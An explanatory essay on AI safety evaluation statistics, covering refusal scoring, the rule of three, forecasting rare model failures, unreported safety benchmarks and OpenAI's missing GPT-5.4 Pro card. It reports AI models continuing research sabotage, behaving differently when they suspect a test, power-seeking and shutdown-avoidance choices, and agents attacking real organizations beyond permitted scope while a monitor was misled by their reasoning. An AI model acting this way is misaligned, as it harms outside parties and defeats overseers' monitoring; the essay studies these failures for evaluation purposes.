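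That rule suits an exam, but it can penalize sensible behavior. When *JMed48k* removed the images from some questions, GPT-5 models occasionally left the answer blank and explained that the figure was missing. Those replies counted as wrong, so the models could have scored higher by guessing.

Some scoring programs make the opposite mistake. *Eywa* (2026), a paper on long-term memory for AI agents, reports that one memory benchmark's scorer can give credit for a refusal even when the question has an answer. The paper's corrected score gives such refusals zero.

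A single number is especially misleading in tests of dangerous skills. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tests AI agents on hacking challenges, counts refused runs as failures and also reports the refusal rate. If an agent succeeds in 30 of 100 runs and refuses 20, its success rate is 30%, or 37.5% of the runs it didn't refuse. The 30% describes what an ordinary user would get. For estimating what someone could do after getting around the refusals, 37.5% is a better starting point, although the refused tasks may be harder or easier than the others.

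Rerunning a question makes the most sense after a crash in the tester's own equipment, since such crashes usually have nothing to do with the model's answer. How to treat a time-out depends on the purpose of the test. If speed is part of the task, a time-out is a failure, but if the limit only saves money, the tester can raise it for every model and run the question again. Rerunning until a model gives a usable answer is riskier, because a model that breaks down on hard questions then gets extra attempts.

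Separate counts also help when grades are missing. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) studied 25 AI models that grade other models' work, and recorded refusals separately from unreadable verdicts. Both leave the grade blank, but better formatting instructions might fix only the unreadable verdicts.

Preference questions have no wrong answers, so a refusal can't sensibly count as a failure, and a rerun may only produce another refusal. Hung's table of refusals and malformed answers by model is therefore itself a result, and it includes the three models that the main analysis had to drop.

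## Forecasting rare failures after a test that found none

A safety test that finds no failures adds a zero to the score table. The results still missing are those from the millions of times the model will be used after its release. The more likely the test was to find any failure that existed, the stronger the evidence the zero provides about those later uses.

### How much a clean test counts

In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, the medical statisticians Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it shows no significant difference between two treatments. One trial of two treatments for bleeding veins included 100 patients, although a calculation had shown that it needed 1,800. With so few patients, it had only a 5% chance of a significant result if a worthwhile difference existed. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally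 effective, but their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

Such mistakes can be harmful. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks showed a statistically significant benefit, but the combined results showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Altman and Bland blame the weak individual results for a long delay in recognizing the benefit.

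Philosophers of science have replied that the slogan is false if taken literally. They use the law of likelihood, under which an observation favors the hypothesis that made it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. Suppose that searchers have a 1% chance of finding a fossil intermediate between two species if the species share an ancestor, and a 0.1% chance if they don't. Finding one favors shared ancestry by 10 to 1. Finding none favors separate ancestry, because the probability of finding none is 99.9% if the species have separate ancestors and 99% if they share one. But the ratio is only 1.009, so the failed search is very weak evidence.

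The two positions are compatible. If a test has probability d of finding a failure that exists, and never raises a false alarm, then

odds of a failure after a clean test = odds before × (1 − d)

A clean test cuts the odds twentyfold when d is 95% but barely changes them when d is 5%. The trial of 100 patients was even less informative because significance tests can raise false alarms, usually 5% of the time when there is no real difference. A non-significant result therefore had a probability of about 95% whether or not the treatments differed. The factor 1 − d works like the likelihood ratio of silence, except that here someone ran the test and reported the result.

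### The rule of three

If a model fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. When p is one in a thousand, a test of 100 trials has a 9.5% chance of finding at least one failure, a test of 1,000 has a 63% chance, and a test of 3,000 has a 95% chance.

The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean test would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

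Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three.

| Clean trials | 95% upper limit | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If the true failure rate were above 0.3%, a test of 1,000 trials would have found a failure at least 95% of the time. That 95% describes the test, not the probability that the model is safe. The true rate may be far below 0.3%, or zero.

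### What the rule takes for granted

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that the test inputs have the same distribution as inputs in real use, and that testers would recognize a failure if they saw one.

Trials are not independent when a tester reuses prompts. Suppose 1,000 trials consist of 50 prompts with 20 answers each, and each prompt either always causes the failure or never does. The tester has effectively run only 50 trials, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 6% instead of 0.3%.

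If graders miss some failures, the limit rises in inverse proportion to the share they catch. If they catch only half, p in the derivation becomes p/2, and the limit from 1,000 clean trials doubles to 0.6%.

Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) show how hard these conditions are to meet. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published in April 2026, describes 297 scenarios in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company. None of the four Claude models tested sabotaged the research unprompted. If the 297 scenarios were independent draws from real use, the upper limit on each model's rate of unprompted sabotage would be about 1%.

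AISI's scenarios weren't independent samples of real use. AISI built them by combining research goals, methods and threats to the model's continued operation, so many have elements in common. All four models could also reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked, and a model that behaves better when it suspects a test would look safer than it is. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reported no sabotage in an earlier round and warned that a model might hold back until it was confident it wouldn't be caught.

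The result changed when AISI gave the models a work history in which sabotage had already begun. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. Models may seldom meet such a history in practice, so these percentages aren't estimates of how often they would sabotage real research. But they show that a model's sabotage rate can be zero in one set of scenarios and 7% in another.

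### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three uses only whether each trial failed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper mainly by Anthropic researchers, also use how close each query came to causing a failure. A model's answers vary between attempts, so a query that it refuses at first may get a harmful answer on the ten-thousandth attempt. The elicitation probability of a query is the probability that one answer to it shows the unwanted behavior.

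A few queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities often account for most of the risk, and a larger deployment will include queries with even higher probabilities. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate Q(n), the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. They measure it for small n and extrapolate to large n.

To extrapolate, they need a scale on which the extremes follow a straight line. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

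ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory shows that, under fairly general conditions, the highest values of a random quantity follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, for which, at high scores,

ln(share of queries with a score above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line. Because a is negative, higher scores are rarer. Converting back to probabilities gives a power law, in which C is a constant:

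−ln Q(n) = C × n^(1/a)

In practical terms, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the top elicitation probability by the same fraction. Suppose a test of 1,000 queries shows that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. In powers of ten, the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third, the forecast is:

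| Number of queries, n | Exponent | Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no failure. Yet a deployment of 100,000 queries is forecast to include a query that causes the failure in about one of every 60 answers.

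Many small risks can also add up. The chance of at least one failure, when each query gets one answer, is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

With 100,000 queries that each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, this comes to 63%, even though no single query is dangerous.

### How well the forecasts did

For the main check, Jones and colleagues used a language model to write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, asking how to make it. They gave the queries to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. To save computation, they usually measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the model's token probabilities without sampling answers. They made each forecast from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared it with the results on 10,000 to 90,000 others.

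Their baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The errors below are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Error of Gumbel method | Error of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability for the harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries that make a key word of the instructions likely | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
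| Chance of at least one harmful sentence, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The last row comes from a separate experiment, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Its queries were 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's choices on such questions may not match its behavior in open-ended work.

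The Gumbel method clearly beats the baseline, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Its forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. A developer who relies on one forecast can't tell which group it belongs to, and the method doesn't produce uncertainty ranges.

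The direction of the errors matters too, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The Gumbel forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. In another experiment, which used forecasts to choose between two models for writing attack prompts, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further they extrapolated.

The probability of one harmful sentence also leaves out answers that give the same instructions in other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and checked whether a key word appeared anywhere. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but these probabilities were much higher to begin with, which leaves less room for large errors on this scale. The forecasts were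 right 75% of the time about whether at least one query would produce the key word in more than half of its answers.

The fit depends on ten points, and small changes in the slope can greatly change the forecast. In the worked example, the exponent shrinks to 0.67 of its value with each tenfold increase. At that pace, about one query in 2.4 billion would cause the failure at least half the time. If the true factor were 0.75, such queries would be some 400 times rarer, about one in a trillion. This sensitivity helps explain why the baseline forecast the frequency of dangerous queries so badly.

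Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, but argue that reaching billions of queries takes only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude, and the experiments don't show that the line stays straight that far.

### Finding rare outputs with fewer samples

Measuring small elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling is expensive, and Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling as a cheaper way. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, developed it. They sample answers from an unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful ones often, and weight each harmful answer by

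probability under the real model / probability under the unsafe version

Suppose the real model gives a harmful answer to some query once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version does so half the time. A tester who drew 500 samples from the real model would see no harmful answer 95% of the time. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 250 answers would be harmful, with an average weight of 0.0002. The estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of about this size. The method counts only harmful answers that the unsafe version produces, so that version must produce the kinds the real model would give.

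Even with better estimates for each query, evaluators still have to choose which queries to test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same source, and its experiments never vary that source. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) varied the source of prompts in a study of how often 12 models consume extreme amounts of computing resources. The estimated probabilities differed substantially between models and between prompt sources. A rare-failure rate therefore applies to a particular model and population of prompts.

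*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that an estimate that is too low can hide a real failure, while one that is too high wastes auditors' time. It proposes scoring such estimates with a family of rules that have an adjustable penalty for each kind of error. Under a rule that penalizes low estimates heavily, the 34% of Gumbel forecasts that were too low would matter more than the average error.

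### Failures under conditions nobody had tested

In 2026, AI models entered or attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The developers had tested these models extensively, but not under the conditions that led to the incidents.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude had to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. In some runs, it went on to attack real organizations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real. Its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave signs of being both simulated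 and real and had no intended solution within its scope.

For a failure that appears only under such conditions, the earlier audits had a d close to zero, so passing them was almost no evidence. The overall failure rate is

share of uses with the condition × failure rate under the condition

Suppose a condition arises in one use in 100,000 and the model then fails 80% of the time, which makes eight failures in a million uses. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen uses has only a 1% chance of including the condition, but two runs under the condition would reveal the failure 96% of the time. Extrapolating from the ten most dangerous queries wouldn't help if none of them involved the condition.

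Anthropic's follow-up tests resemble this example. The company built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because an automated auditor tried to provoke the behavior. Nobody knows how often such conditions arise in real use. In every run with a harmful action, the model had also expressed the belief that the situation was at least partly fake, which was true in these tests.

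A clean result in one area can be weak evidence about another. In AISI's sabotage tests, Claude Opus 4.7 had the best record of the four models, with no sabotage even when the work history invited it. But in four runs of Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises, it attacked a real company after recognizing that the company was real. These attacks don't invalidate the sabotage results, because the sabotage tests measured a different behavior.

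The search for incidents could also miss some. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs and found six, across three incidents, that had broken into real systems. That is about one run in 23,500, so a random check of 1,000 runs would have had a 4% chance of including any of them. But the review had missed a set of runs with internet access, which included a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents, but no others as severe. This is reassuring, but a scan that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four 5% of the time.

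A failure can be hard to recognize even with the transcript. One of Anthropic's monitors, an AI model that reads transcripts, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in its incident, because Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

AISI had its own incident in July. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Years of uneventful tests with weaker models were therefore poor evidence about how stronger ones would behave under the same settings.

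Nine of the ten runs came from Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total, and one came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35. The other five models had no such runs, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. Nine runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%, which is higher than the 21% observed for Mythos 5. That calculation also assumes the runs were independent, but some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left online.

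Both organizations have since added the missing conditions to their tests. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

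## Safety benchmarks that developers leave unreported

Outsiders can assess the failures described above because Anthropic and AISI published them. But when developers release a model, they report results on far fewer shared safety benchmarks than shared capability benchmarks. Anyone who ranks developers on safety has to decide how to score the missing results, and that decision can determine which one ranks first.

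### What developers highlight at release

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded the benchmarks that 11 large developers mentioned when they announced 139 models in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks, of which 63.2% were mentioned by only one developer and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The most popular, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and 27 releases highlighted no benchmarks. In a table with one row per developer and one column per benchmark, these mentions would fill only 17% to 21% of the cells.

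Some results are missing for ordinary reasons. The releases include image, audio and video models, and math contest benchmarks don't apply to these. Developers also created or helped create 36 of the benchmarks, and their rivals may need time to adopt a new test or may not want to.

Baack and colleagues found that none of the benchmarks highlighted in developers' announcements dealt with bias, harm or safety. They deliberately left out system cards, where developers usually put such results, so their finding describes what developers advertise, which may be very different from what they test or disclose. The finding also depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. Some researchers would include SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that ranks eighth in the study's list of popular benchmarks.

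### The AI Index table

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts unreported results by checking seven leading models against two lists of nine benchmarks. The first list covers general capabilities, and the second covers "responsible AI", which includes fairness, security and factuality. The second list includes BBQ (social bias), Cybench (hacking), WMDP (knowledge useful for making weapons) and StrongREJECT (resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards).

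| Model | Capability benchmarks reported | Responsible-AI benchmarks reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

By this count, developers reported 57% of the possible capability results and 8% of the responsible-AI results. Stanford HAI notes that only Claude Opus 4.5 has results on more than two of the responsible-AI benchmarks. It adds that developers run internal tests but rarely publish them in a form that outsiders can compare, so an empty cell doesn't necessarily mean that a developer is ignoring safety.

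The chapter doesn't explain how its compilers chose the benchmarks or which documents they searched, and its row for Grok 4.1 is incomplete. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes the company's pre-release safety tests for potential for abuse, worrying tendencies and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers' safety practices, lists WMDP and Cybench among those tests. VentureBeat reported that Grok 4.1 never succeeded on a third benchmark from the chapter's list, MakeMeSay, which tests whether a model can manipulate a conversation partner into saying a particular word.

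Adding these three results raises the number of responsible-AI results from five to eight out of 63. Grok 4.1 now ties with Claude Opus 4.5, so the statement that Claude Opus 4.5 stood alone no longer holds. Most cells are still empty, so the overall pattern is unchanged.

Developers also published many safety results that the list does not cover. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* describes two from the same card. On MASK, a test of honesty, the deception rate rose from 0.43 for Grok 4 to 0.46 or 0.49, depending on the version of Grok 4.1. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, rose from 0.07 to 0.19 or 0.23. xAI published both results even though they made the new model look worse.

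Other cards show the same mismatch. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports how often attackers could hijack the model in AgentDojo, a simulated environment with malicious tools and users. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has sections on WMDP, which is on the list, and on the Virology Capabilities Test and CyberGym, which aren't. One of Anthropic's system cards includes Cybench alongside a trial of how much the model helps people with virology, and attempts by government testers to draw out dangerous abilities. The virology trial is probably more informative about the risk of biological weapons than a multiple-choice benchmark, but a table of shared benchmarks doesn't count it.

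The AI Index table is therefore better evidence that developers don't use common safety tests than that they don't disclose safety results. The lack of common tests is still a problem, because nobody can tell which model is safer by comparing Anthropic's virology trial with xAI's deception rate.

### Missing settings behind published scores

A reported result can also lack information. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combined public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked whether each result came with the basic settings needed to repeat the test. For most benchmarks, they looked for the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum answer length. For tests of AI agents, they also looked for the evaluation plan and its limits.

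Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of the test settings. The length limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. No agent test was reported with a plan or limits. These settings can matter a great deal. In Hung's preference study, about a third of Hermes's answers reached the length limit.

For 180 model-benchmark pairs, both the developer and an outside tester reported a result. The outside testers' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' records contained none. The records come from a shared archive, so a developer may have given a setting in a footnote that nobody copied into it. But a reader who relies on the archive can't tell whether two scores came from comparable tests.

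For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which different organizations had reported the same metric, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5%. But among all pairs with more than one reporting party, only 7.2% had scores that differed by that much, so the rate of disagreement depends heavily on which results are counted. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance, which can easily produce such a gap on a short test.

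Developers were the only source for 15.1% of the results on agent benchmarks but just 0.8% of those on safety benchmarks, where independent testing is more common. When a developer leaves out a safety score, it is therefore worth checking whether someone else has published it before treating it as missing.

### Are published scores inflated or selected?

A developer can mislead readers by overstating its scores or by publishing only the good ones. Epoch AI checked for overstatement by comparing eight developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, with its own scores for the same models. It used one model from each developer.

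| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
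| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and the smallest p-value is 0.32. Epoch AI concludes that systematic overstatement is rare.

The test could have missed modest inflation, because it would flag a single model only if the published score was off by about four to six points. Averaging across models gives a more precise estimate. Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch used one from an outside tester that Mistral had endorsed. The other seven scores were on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch's, with a standard error of about 1.0 if the errors are independent. That is compatible with no inflation or with average inflation of up to about three points.

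Epoch and the developers also used the same 198 questions, so chance in the selection of questions should affect both scores alike. Epoch's standard errors are about as large as that chance variation would produce, which suggests that they overstate the noise in the differences between the scores. Comparing answers question by question could probably detect smaller discrepancies.

The comparison covers one popular benchmark and at most one model per developer, the best that Epoch had tested. Anyone with access to a model can run GPQA Diamond, so a developer who invented a score would risk embarrassment. Outsiders can't easily repeat a safety test that uses secret questions or an unreleased version of the model, so accurate reporting on GPQA Diamond is weaker evidence that developers report those results accurately.

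The comparison also can't detect selective reporting, because it covers only published scores. A developer that published only its best results would pass Epoch's check if those scores were accurate. Baack and colleagues' results show how much freedom developers have to choose what they report, but not how often they use it to hide a bad result. The available evidence therefore suggests that readers should worry more about which scores are missing than about whether published capability scores are false.

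### Four ways to score a blank

The choice of rule for handling missing scores matters even when every published score is accurate. Suppose four safety tests are scored from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. Developer A reports 80 on each of the first two and nothing on the others. Developer B reports 85, 85, 65 and 65, for an average of 75.

To predict A's missing scores, assume that A would do 20 points worse on the last two tests, as B did. That gives 60 for each. (BenchPress would base the prediction on many more models and benchmarks.)

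| Rule for A's blanks | A | B | Who comes first | What the rule rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as zero | 40 | 75 | B | Reporting every result, even a bad one |
| Leave them out of the average | 80 | 75 | A | Skipping hard tests |
| Use predicted scores | 70 | 75 | B | Hiding results that are worse than predicted |
| Show the possible range | 40–90 | 75 | Undecided | Depends on which end of the range readers use |

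If A has run the last two tests and scored 30 on both, publishing those results would make its average 55. A would gain 15 points by publishing under the first rule, but it would lose 25 points if the index leaves blanks out and 15 if the index uses predicted scores. Under those last two rules, A has an incentive to withhold the results.

If A had instead scored 75 on both tests, its true average would be 77.5, and it should rank above B. A could prove this by publishing the scores, but if it kept them secret for security reasons or never ran the tests, the index that uses predictions would wrongly rank B first. Predicted scores are reasonable for tests that nobody ran because of the cost, but they are a poor basis for holding developers to account, because a developer can withhold a bad result and get an average one instead.

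As with Manski's bounds, extra assumptions can narrow the range. If each missing score is within ten points of the prediction, A's average is between 65 and 75, so B is at least as good.

An index could also compare the developers only on the tests that both reported. B would then win 85 to 80, but the index would ignore half of B's results. With many developers, there may be no test that all of them reported.

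### How two indexes treat non-disclosure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) openly uses the first rule. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company evaluates its model's risks before release and publishes the results. A company gets no credit for an indicator on which it discloses too little.

Zero is the right score here because the index measures disclosure. A company could earn the same credit for publishing a terrible result on a risk test as for publishing an excellent one. IBM's score of 95, the highest in the index's history, means that IBM discloses a great deal about its model, not that the model is safe. xAI and Midjourney had the lowest score, 14.

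The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the drop may be due to changes in the index, because Wan and colleagues rewrote many indicators and added companies. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

A low score can also reflect how little work a company put into the exercise. The researchers asked companies to submit transparency reports and gathered the information themselves for six that didn't, including Anthropic and xAI. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. They may have been more open to begin with or known where to find the answers.

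The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, tries to grade safety itself. For the Summer 2026 edition of its index, seven experts graded nine companies from A to F in six areas, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The index has no fixed rule for missing information. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averages their grades.

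In practice, a developer that says nothing about its risk tests gets a grade close to zero. The grading sheets list tests of biological, chemical and hacking risks as "Not Mentioned" for DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral Large 3, and all three companies received an F for risk assessment. xAI published some tests and received a D−, although one reviewer saw "gaping holes" in those tests.

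The experts disagreed more about governance. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that there were also no reports of whistleblowers or of retaliation against them. All three received an F in governance too. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice when companies control what they disclose.

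Outside testing can separate the two to some extent. The institute's "Current Harms" grade uses several safety benchmarks with published scores for many companies' models, along with incidents and other evidence. Alibaba received an F for risk assessment but a C− for current harms, and reviewers found its benchmark results stronger than expected. Mistral received an F in both areas. Alibaba's silence about its risk tests was therefore a poor guide to its model's results on these benchmarks, though the benchmarks don't cover all the same dangers.

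### Should a blank cost points?

The best reason to penalize blanks is that developers respond to incentives. They know whether they ran a test and what the result was, while outsiders often don't, so it makes sense to put the burden on them. If a blank scores zero, no developer can raise its ranking by withholding a result, and a developer with nothing to hide can avoid the penalty by publishing.

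The argument is stronger where the law requires disclosure. According to the Future of Life Institute's grading sheets, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require large developers to summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, and the results, when they release a new frontier model. A developer that omits the summary has failed in this duty, whatever the tests found.

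Scoring an unreported safety benchmark as zero usually gives a wrong estimate of the model's safety. On a test of refusing harmful requests, a zero would mean that the model never refuses. A developer that skipped the test would get the same score as one whose model failed completely. The same penalty also can't be right both for a developer that skipped a test because it cost too much and for one that hid its result.

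Penalties also depend on who writes the list. An index that deducted points for every blank in the AI Index table would give Anthropic no credit for its virology trial and xAI none for publishing its deception rate. Developers could respond by dropping such tests in favor of those on the list. Lists also go out of date. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of the Cybench challenges it attempted, and Anthropic says that models have now solved nearly all tests of that type. A developer that replaced Cybench with a harder hacking test would lose points, even though the harder test would be better science.

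A missing fairness result can mean that the test wasn't relevant. Stanford HAI notes that a fairness measure suited to a hiring tool may not apply in a clinic. Small developers may also lack the money to run every test on a long list, while a large company can pay for dozens of easy ones.

Most of these objections apply to using one number for both disclosure and safety. An index can score the two separately, counting a missing result as zero for disclosure and as a range of possible scores for safety. In the example, A would get credit for reporting two of four tests and have a safety score between 40 and 90, while B would get credit for all four and have a safety score of 75. A regulator could fine A for the missing reports without claiming that its model is dangerous, and a cautious buyer could choose B. Evaluation Cards similarly shows readers which settings a developer left out, but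 assigns no grade.

The index would still need to accept a good substitute for a listed test and excuse tests that don't apply. That takes judgment, and experts will sometimes disagree, but they can publish their reasons for each exception.

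## GPT-5.4 Pro and the meaning of a missing safety report

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on March 5, 2026. Pro was slower and much more expensive, and OpenAI offered it to people who wanted the best performance on complex tasks. Only Thinking had a system card, and the public had no safety results for Pro. This is a larger gap than the unreported benchmarks discussed in the previous section.

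### What OpenAI published and what critics inferred

OpenAI's 34-page *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports tests of harmful content, jailbreaks, biology, hacking, deception and AI research. Two outside organizations, Irregular and Apollo Research, tested near-final versions of the model. The card never mentions GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI's release announcement gave Pro's scores on some capability benchmarks, so readers could see that Pro was very capable but not how it did on any safety test.

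Critics concluded that, as far as outsiders could tell, OpenAI had released Pro without safety tests. They were willing to bet that OpenAI hadn't tested Pro internally as thoroughly as GPT-5.4 Thinking. They thought a catastrophe was very unlikely, largely because OpenAI's filters for dangerous requests also covered Pro, but they objected to the precedent. They had noticed the problem by accident, when they spent about $6,000 running a biology benchmark on the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro and found no official result to compare with theirs.

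The critics later added corrections saying that OpenAI had skipped separate cards for Pro versions since at least o3-pro in 2025, and that Pro was probably not a separate model. The GPT-5 system card of August 2025 had described that generation's Pro version as GPT-5 Thinking with a setting that uses "parallel test time compute". Roughly, the model works through a problem several times at once, and the system combines the attempts or picks the best. OpenAI therefore treated the ordinary model's safety results as strong proxies for Pro's and didn't repeat most of the tests. It made an exception for biology, because the model was near the level at which the company requires stronger safeguards.

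OpenAI didn't repeat this explanation in the GPT-5.4 card, but it did seven weeks later in its next card. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) again calls the ordinary model's results strong proxies, and adds that OpenAI tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. OpenAI therefore most likely published no GPT-5.4 Pro card because it was following a standing policy that it didn't mention. It may still have run safety tests on GPT-5.4 Pro without publishing the results.

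### How good a proxy is the ordinary model?

Running attempts in parallel can greatly raise a model's success rate. If a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, ten independent attempts will include at least one solution 65% of the time. Pro would gain that much only if it always selected a correct answer when one of its attempts found it. OpenAI acknowledges in the March card that its tests give a lower bound on what a model can do, and that longer runs or different supporting software could reveal more capability.

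The GPT-5.5 card allows a rough check, because OpenAI published a few separate results for GPT-5.5 Pro.

| Test | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biochemistry | 30.97% | 32.32% | 39.26% |
| Hard-to-find knowledge relevant to biological threats | Below 80% | Below 80% | 81.67% |

(Experts reached 80% on the second test. The models' scores on it don't count refusals as successes.)

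In biochemistry, switching from GPT-5.5 to its Pro version added 6.9 points, about five times the gain from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5 but far below the 30-point jump that OpenAI had decided in advance would call for further investigation. On the second test, of the two, only the Pro version passed the expert baseline. The ordinary model is therefore an imperfect proxy for the Pro version, at least for biology.

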